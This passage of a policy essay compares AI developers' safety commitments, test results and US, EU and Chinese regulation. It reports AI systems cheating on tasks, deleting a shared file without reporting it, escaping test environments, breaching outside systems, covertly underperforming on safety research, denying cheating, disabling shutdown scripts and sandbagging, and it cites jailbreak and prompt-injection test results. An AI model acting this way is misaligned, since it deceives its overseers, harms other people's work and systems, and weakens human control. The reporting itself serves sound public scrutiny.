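In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models and protect the model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies against these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent.

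Those scores measure only what outsiders can see, and companies may be doing more. A company with excellent security, for example, has good reason to keep the details from potential thieves. Still, outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies, and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven experts then assigned the grades. The table shows the grades for the five American developers, counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google.

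| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
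| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten human survival. The reviewers called existing efforts "entirely inadequate". They questioned the industry's reliance on checking a model's inner workings or written reasoning for signs of trouble, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

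The reviewers also found problems with who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting bad test results to release decisions.

By the time of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have created a lasting replacement. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Those reversals matter more for abuse of power than for accidents, and they suggest that promises about who may use a model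 last no longer than promises about how to test it.

The index has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter regulation, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential. The overall grade also doesn't reliably reflect broken promises. Reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, but its score fell only from 2.67 in December to 2.66 in July because gains in other areas, such as governance, offset much of the loss.

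### Which models cheat?

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because a company cannot improve its result by writing a better policy document. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

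Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios, ran each version of a scenario five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports most of these results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
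| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. This uncertainty makes small differences near the top unreliable, but it cannot explain a gap of 62 percentage points. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

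A model's nationality predicts little about its conduct. American companies made both the best and the worst performer. Models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst but still did better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Nationality has some predictive value, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, but American models' cheating rates ranged from one run in 100 to six in ten. The developer is also an imperfect guide, because Google's two models cheated at different rates.

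A low score on this test also doesn't make a model safe in general. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan used more ordinary tasks and included newer models, so it is hard to tell how much the best models have improved.

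The risk of an accident may depend more on the least careful company than on the average one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies build equally powerful models, and that four of them each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe while the fifth has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5 percent. If the four careful companies eliminated their risk entirely, the total would still be 10 percent. If a law instead made the fifth company as careful as the others, the total would fall to about 4.9 percent. A careless company would be less of a worry if it were far behind the frontier. Voluntary commitments work best on companies that already want to be careful, but a law can also bind those that don't.

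### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted by PC Gamer.

The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the next version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many outsiders thought the promise was firm.

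Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in force. In April, it added that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

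In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, also commits the company to following its own industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

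Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause might make the world less safe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It had also found its thresholds ambiguous, as the biology tests show, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest standards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies.

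Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company with the best safety grades was saying that the lack of government action had made one of its commitments harder to keep, which is important evidence against the argument, often made by defenders of light regulation, that companies will be careful without being forced. The effect is hard to measure, because the exception for competitors dates from 2024, before Trump returned to office, and Biden's reporting rules would not have made any rival pause. Still, company policy is a weaker substitute for federal rules if it depends partly on what the government does.

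Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer honesty about what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they also note that breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and that keeping it would have been a believable warning to everyone else because of what Anthropic would have given up. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would have less effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its reports require outside review only in limited circumstances.

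The immediate loss of safety was probably small, because the old promise had a large gap and the existing safeguards stayed in place. The loss of trust was larger. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Such commitments do have some value, since the 2023 policy led Anthropic to build better safeguards. But a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment just before it becomes a burden, which is when the commitment matters most.

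### Is Anthropic "not a safe AI company"?

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic planned to go public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

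The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, promoted the statement in its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Some are or have been Anthropic's competitors, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although four months earlier his institute had ranked Anthropic first.

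Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, when its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its scaling policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

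Both sides have a point, because Anthropic can be safer than competitors such as xAI without being safe. The safety index supports Anthropic's comparison with its competitors, and the company's newest models did much better than most on the cheating tests. The word "quietly" is also unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change in a long public post and admitted where the old policy had failed. But Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company lacks a plan for controlling the systems it is trying to build, which is strong evidence for the statement's central charge.

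### How much credit do companies deserve for disclosure?

The companies themselves have revealed many of their failures, including the escapes from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems, according to Mascellino.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior, and the company did not find the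 exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI said it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of those tasks.

This is a serious problem for any company that hopes to use AI to make AI safer, because a model that secretly does bad safety research could lead its developers to believe they had solved problems they had not. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing the result, because it found the problem internally and outsiders were unlikely to discover it.

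OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of openness, because Faisal reports that Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. A company has much less to gain from silence once the victim is looking for the culprit. Outsiders also find problems by testing models. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes a British evaluation in which agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions online.

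Counting published incidents would be a bad way to compare companies, since one that never looked for problems would appear perfect. Disclosure helps other developers avoid the same mistake and gives lawmakers something to act on. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the summer's incidents. But disclosure makes the next accident less likely only if somebody fixes the cause, and it gives no information about the incidents that companies chose not to publish.

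### Why competition strains restraint

Suppose two companies each need three more months to finish testing a new model. If both wait, neither loses much. If only one waits, the other may win its customers and investors, and an undertested model still reaches the public. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry even if both would prefer to wait. A law that made both wait would remove that reason.

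The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies more reason to weaken their commitments. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade the companies for the safety index, says that the capabilities race "has become more extreme" and that companies now plan to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe.

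Competition can make companies more careful. After Anthropic published its 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Businesses also have good reason to prefer an agent that does not delete other people's files. But customers reward care mainly when they benefit from it themselves. A bank may pay more for a reliable chatbot, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Companies can also copy each other's retreats, and Williams and Freund feared that others would use Anthropic's as an excuse for their own.

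Anthropic's stock offering may add to the pressure, because public shareholders can punish a company for a costly delay. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) values the company at $1 trillion and describes its split with parts of the safety movement that helped create it.

### What European law requires

The same American companies do have binding safety duties in Europe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain roughly the information the code calls for.

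Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, 300 times the maximum for a single violation of California's law.

The Commission may soon use these powers. It had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one during a test, which is how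 the known escapes happened.

European law also gives only limited support to the claim that American AI leadership is safer. It could make American developers more careful, but European institutions would deserve the credit, and the law applies equally to Chinese developers that sell their models in Europe. The law also hasn't guaranteed care so far. The French company Mistral came last in the 2026 safety index, although the index's evidence predates the Commission's new enforcement powers.

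## Are Chinese developers and regulators more or less careful?

China regulates AI far more than the United States does, but most of its binding rules support censorship or protect consumers, and its main guidance on loss of control over AI is voluntary. Chinese developers have published much less safety work than OpenAI or Anthropic, and their models have been easier to misuse in tests. Several of these developers took more precautions in the autumn of 2026.

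### What Chinese law requires

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national Chinese regulations on AI since 2021. The early ones dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The one with the greatest effect came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and covers generative AI that the public can use.

Under that regulation, a company must screen its training data, test its model and register it with the government before release. The test includes thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. At first, some companies waited months for approval, and others abandoned generative AI for industrial applications.

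The United States does not require a comparable exam. American developers choose whether to let the National Security Agency examine a model, and the agency cannot block its release. But the Chinese exam mainly tests what a model says about politics and society. A model could give the approved answer to every question and still break out of its developer's test environment or help someone build a biological weapon. The regulation also covers only models that the public uses, so it would not apply to an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

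Beijing has since paid more attention to the welfare of ordinary users. Developers must label AI-generated content, and a newer rule covers AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Children may not have AI partners, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* describes other duties. A provider that notices signs of addiction must warn the user, such as with a pop-up. It must also remind all users after two hours of continuous use, and it may not prolong a conversation to stop them from leaving. Providers need a security assessment when they launch such a service, and again after major technical changes or when they pass 1 million registered users.

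The companion rule addresses harm that developers do not intend, which can be serious. In the United States, families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. China is ahead of Washington in regulating this kind of harm, but a rule against addictive chatbots does nothing to keep a frontier model under control.

| Chinese measure | Binding? | Main purpose | Effect on the risk of a catastrophic accident |
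|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI regulation (2023) | Yes | Censorship | Small, but officials could add other tests |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Preventing deception | Small |
| AI companion rule | Yes | Preventing addiction and psychological harm | Small |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Guidance on a wide range of risks, including loss of control | Depends on whether companies follow it |
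| Planned AI law | Not yet law | Rules for the full life cycle of AI | Unknown |

Censorship counts against China on abuse of power, no matter how smoothly its tests run. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Under the official definition of safety, a developer that trains a model to protect the Party from criticism is complying with a safety rule.

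The censorship rules could still help prevent accidents later. Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and that they have learned a lot from years of designing tests and reviewing results. If Beijing decided to examine models for hacking or biological dangers, it would already have a register of developers, experienced staff and the power to delay a release.

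### Do Chinese standards cover loss of control?

Chinese regulators increasingly address AI risks. On September 14, 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition of its guidance on these risks. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

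The framework warns about the same dangers that worry American safety researchers, including models that seize computer permissions without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse after detecting a test, or broke out of isolation and hacked real systems to raise their scores. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task could launch a cyberattack on its own initiative, and that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

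Chinese officials took longer to give such dangers much weight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official white paper on arms control from the same period flagged the use of AI with dangerous chemicals but did not address biological weapons or cyber misuse. By September 2026, *AI Safety in China* was reporting that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

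President Xi Jinping also warned of "loss of control" in a speech in July. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by China specialists, calls it his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. The contributors caution that "controllable" has long been a stock phrase in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. They say it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worry that an AI system might pursue goals of its own.

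The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and TC260 uses it broadly. The risks listed in its framework include foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips, which are a serious problem for Chinese industry but have nothing to do with whether a model obeys its developer. The framework also calls innovation and development the "first priority", so a company could cite it to justify speed as well as caution.

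A company that ignores the framework does not break the law, because TC260 wrote it to build consensus. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the previous edition, observed that the regulator had not rushed to issue more binding law after its generative AI rules and was keeping its influence through yearly updates to the framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* similarly concluded that the AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law added no binding duties.

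Voluntary guidance can become compulsory in China without a new statute. Sheehan explains that Chinese regulations often leave the details to technical standards, which officials, researchers and companies work out together. TC260 has listed AI agent safety among its 2026 priorities, and Concordia reports a proposal for eight new standards on agents, six of them for the next year or two. If a regulator later added such a standard to the pre-release test, developers would have to meet it. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI.

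Until then, American law is stricter in one important respect, because California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay that urges Beijing to act, argues that a binding Chinese rule at least as strong as California's would make China's calls for international cooperation more credible.

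### How Chinese companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded three Chinese developers alongside the American ones. None of the three had published a safety framework.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2026 | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Overall, December 2025 | D (1.12) | D− (0.98) | D (1.02) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
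| Current harms | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |

Anthropic scored 2.66, three times as much as Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese company. But Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, which got 0.65, and both scored higher than Meta on current harms. According to the earlier essay urging Beijing to act, every Chinese frontier company had worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. By July 2026 that was no longer true of the overall scores, mainly because xAI's had nearly halved. xAI still scored slightly higher than all three Chinese companies on risk assessment and safety frameworks.

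The reviewers gave Chinese law part of the credit for these grades, low as they were, writing that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". In their view, leaving everything to the government amounts to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. But they praised Z.ai for building some safety research into its products and having a system for responding to incidents, and Alibaba for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

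Chinese practice has improved since the index came out. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December, lists the changes:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.
- DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
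- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

Leading American developers take the same kinds of precautions, but Chinese companies started late. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. She presents this as the record that Chinese companies are now breaking with, but doesn't say whether all 857 models were Chinese. The companies have also done better for only a few months, so it isn't yet clear whether they will keep it up when a safety test threatens to delay a valuable product.

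### What tests of Chinese models found

In 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task.

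In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks. In one, models tried to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

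The other task was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

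Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That does not show that Moonshot was less careful than its American competitors, because the test did not compare safeguards. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. The results show that Kimi K3 had weak safeguards and limited ability, and that the American models had much more ability that needed safeguarding.

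Chinese developers can control their models closely when the law requires it. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot had evidently put a lot of work into how the model handles political topics in Chinese, the language Chinese regulators care about most. Kimi K3's willingness to attempt hacking suggests that companies focus their effort on what regulators check.

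CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its findings need some caution. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presents the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Politics can also affect what gets published. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 results are harder to dismiss because the British institute took part in the test.

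Chinese evaluators have also found that the leading American models are safer. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, tests models from both countries for dangers in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and scores each model on a Risk Index. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early report from the project, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in every area. Risk from the DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell somewhat. Concordia has no obvious motive to flatter American companies, so this is better evidence than CAISI's.

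Concordia's 2026 updates are less reassuring about the whole field. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

The evidence is thinner on loss of control than on misuse. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University tested five prominent open-weight models and could detect and measure early ingredients of a loss of human control. She does not name the models or compare them by country, so the tests do not show that Chinese models are more prone to this than American ones. Gray Swan's cheating tests do not show that either, since American models had the worst scores.

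### What changes when the weights are public

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The best American models are mostly closed, so their developers can screen requests, ban users and fix a fault for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release such models, warns that people can retrain them to get around built-in safeguards. TC260's framework lists the same problem and adds that nobody can repair every copy of a model after release.

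The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an outside evaluation found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks after launch because of the cyber risk, which would give defenders a little time to find and repair flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model afterward, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

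Moonshot chose to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. For an open-weight model, this may be a better safeguard than teaching it to refuse, because users can strip out refusals and get the full ability back. They would have to train the model further to add an ability it lacks.

Open weights have safety benefits too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on American models blocked its requests as hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defense. Outside researchers can also study them without the developer's permission.

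Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials have so far accepted the risks of open-weight models. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases, which spread Chinese technology around the world while American companies kept even their older models closed.

This makes it harder to predict what China would do if it led. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on an open model that could do relatively little damage that better American models could not already do. Releasing a frontier model as openly would be much more dangerous. But if China led, it would have less need to give its models away to win users, and Alibaba has already kept its most powerful version closed.

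### Less safety work, or less disclosure?

Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the safety index's survey, so their grades depend heavily on what they publish. Chinese developers may do more safety work than they reveal. Regulators review their tests in private, and a company that has satisfied the government may see little point in telling the public. Publishing a fault could also attract unwelcome attention from officials.

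Tests of the models themselves do not depend on what companies disclose, and they suggest that Chinese developers had in fact done less to prevent misuse. If DeepSeek had an undisclosed program against jailbreaking in 2025, it did not work. These tests are much less useful for judging whether a company protects its weights from theft or monitors the agents it uses internally, so a low grade on those subjects could reflect only a lack of disclosure.

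Tencent's system card also shows that a Chinese company can publish detailed safety evidence, so the companies' earlier silence was at least partly a choice. Whatever safety work they did in private, outsiders could not check it and other developers could not learn from it.

China's heavier regulation gives little reason to think that a catastrophic accident is less likely there. Its binding rules mostly change the content of models' answers, while accident risk depends on how developers handle dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have a better record of handling those abilities than any Chinese company, which supports the claim that American AI leadership is safer. But the advantage belongs more to particular companies than to the country, since xAI lacks it and federal policy did little to create it. It may also be shrinking, as Chinese developers were adding safeguards in the autumn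 of 2026, after four of the leading American developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

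## Would stricter rules cost the United States its lead?

Rules that make AI companies disclose their safety work and test their models would shrink the US lead very little. A rule that delayed every new model by many months could shrink it much more. Chip sales to China also affect the lead far more than disclosure and testing rules do.

### The case for fewer rules

Deregulation need not contradict the claim that American AI leadership is safer. Its defenders can argue that if the world is safer when America leads, a rule that slows American companies could make the world more dangerous, even if it makes their models safer.

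The invented risks used earlier, 10 percent under an American lead and 20 percent under a Chinese one, can illustrate when this would be true. If America has an 80 percent chance of leading, the overall risk is 12 percent. A safety rule might lower the American figure to 9 percent. If the rule also cuts America's chance of leading to 60 percent, the overall risk rises to 13.4 percent. If it cuts that chance only to 79 percent, the overall risk falls to 11.3 percent. This rule reduces the overall risk unless it lowers America's chance of leading by more than about 7 percentage points.

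David Sacks, who stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March 2026 but still advises him, is the best-known defender of this view. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He blamed bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He argued that America won the internet through "permissionless innovation", which means letting people build things without asking the government first. He would still address particular risks "in a targeted way".

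Other politicians make the same case. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". It also quotes two companies that would save money with fewer state rules. OpenAI warned the government that such rules could "undermine [U.S.] national security", and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

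The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that, regardless of China, early rules may target the wrong problems because regulators learn more about a new technology by waiting. It recommends that AI rules expire unless officials renew them. Its argument is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but waiting is less attractive if the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

Sacks's argument gets stronger as the US lead shrinks. In 2025 he called it a "fallacy" that America was far enough ahead to do "whatever we wanted", according to CIO Dive. A year later he put the lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

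### How big is the lead, and what sustains it?

Sacks's estimate is reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led its index in that period was American. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months.

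Other measures make the race look closer. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly below the frontier at hacking. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford had found a gap of 1.7 percent in early 2025. The two sources evidently measure different things. A gap in test scores doesn't show how long the trailing country needs to close it.

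The lead depends mainly on computing power, money and people. Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who counted China's AI regulations, thinks these matter much more than policy. Abiri cites an estimate that America has about ten times China's AI computing power. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, and the American figure in the latest Stanford index is $285.9 billion. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, but many of them work abroad, so America also depends on attracting and keeping them.

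American regulation is a poor explanation for Kimi K3's success. When it came out, no American law required developers to get approval for a new model, and California's was the only state law on frontier AI in force. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus also argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but not because America has too much AI regulation. Sacks could fairly answer that he was warning about future rules. In that case, Kimi K3 is evidence that the race is close, but not that regulation is the cause.

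### What would safety rules cost?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of laws like California's and New York's:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities. He guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company doing the same work.
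2. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion training GPT-6. Even at the low end, testing would add only 0.1 percent.
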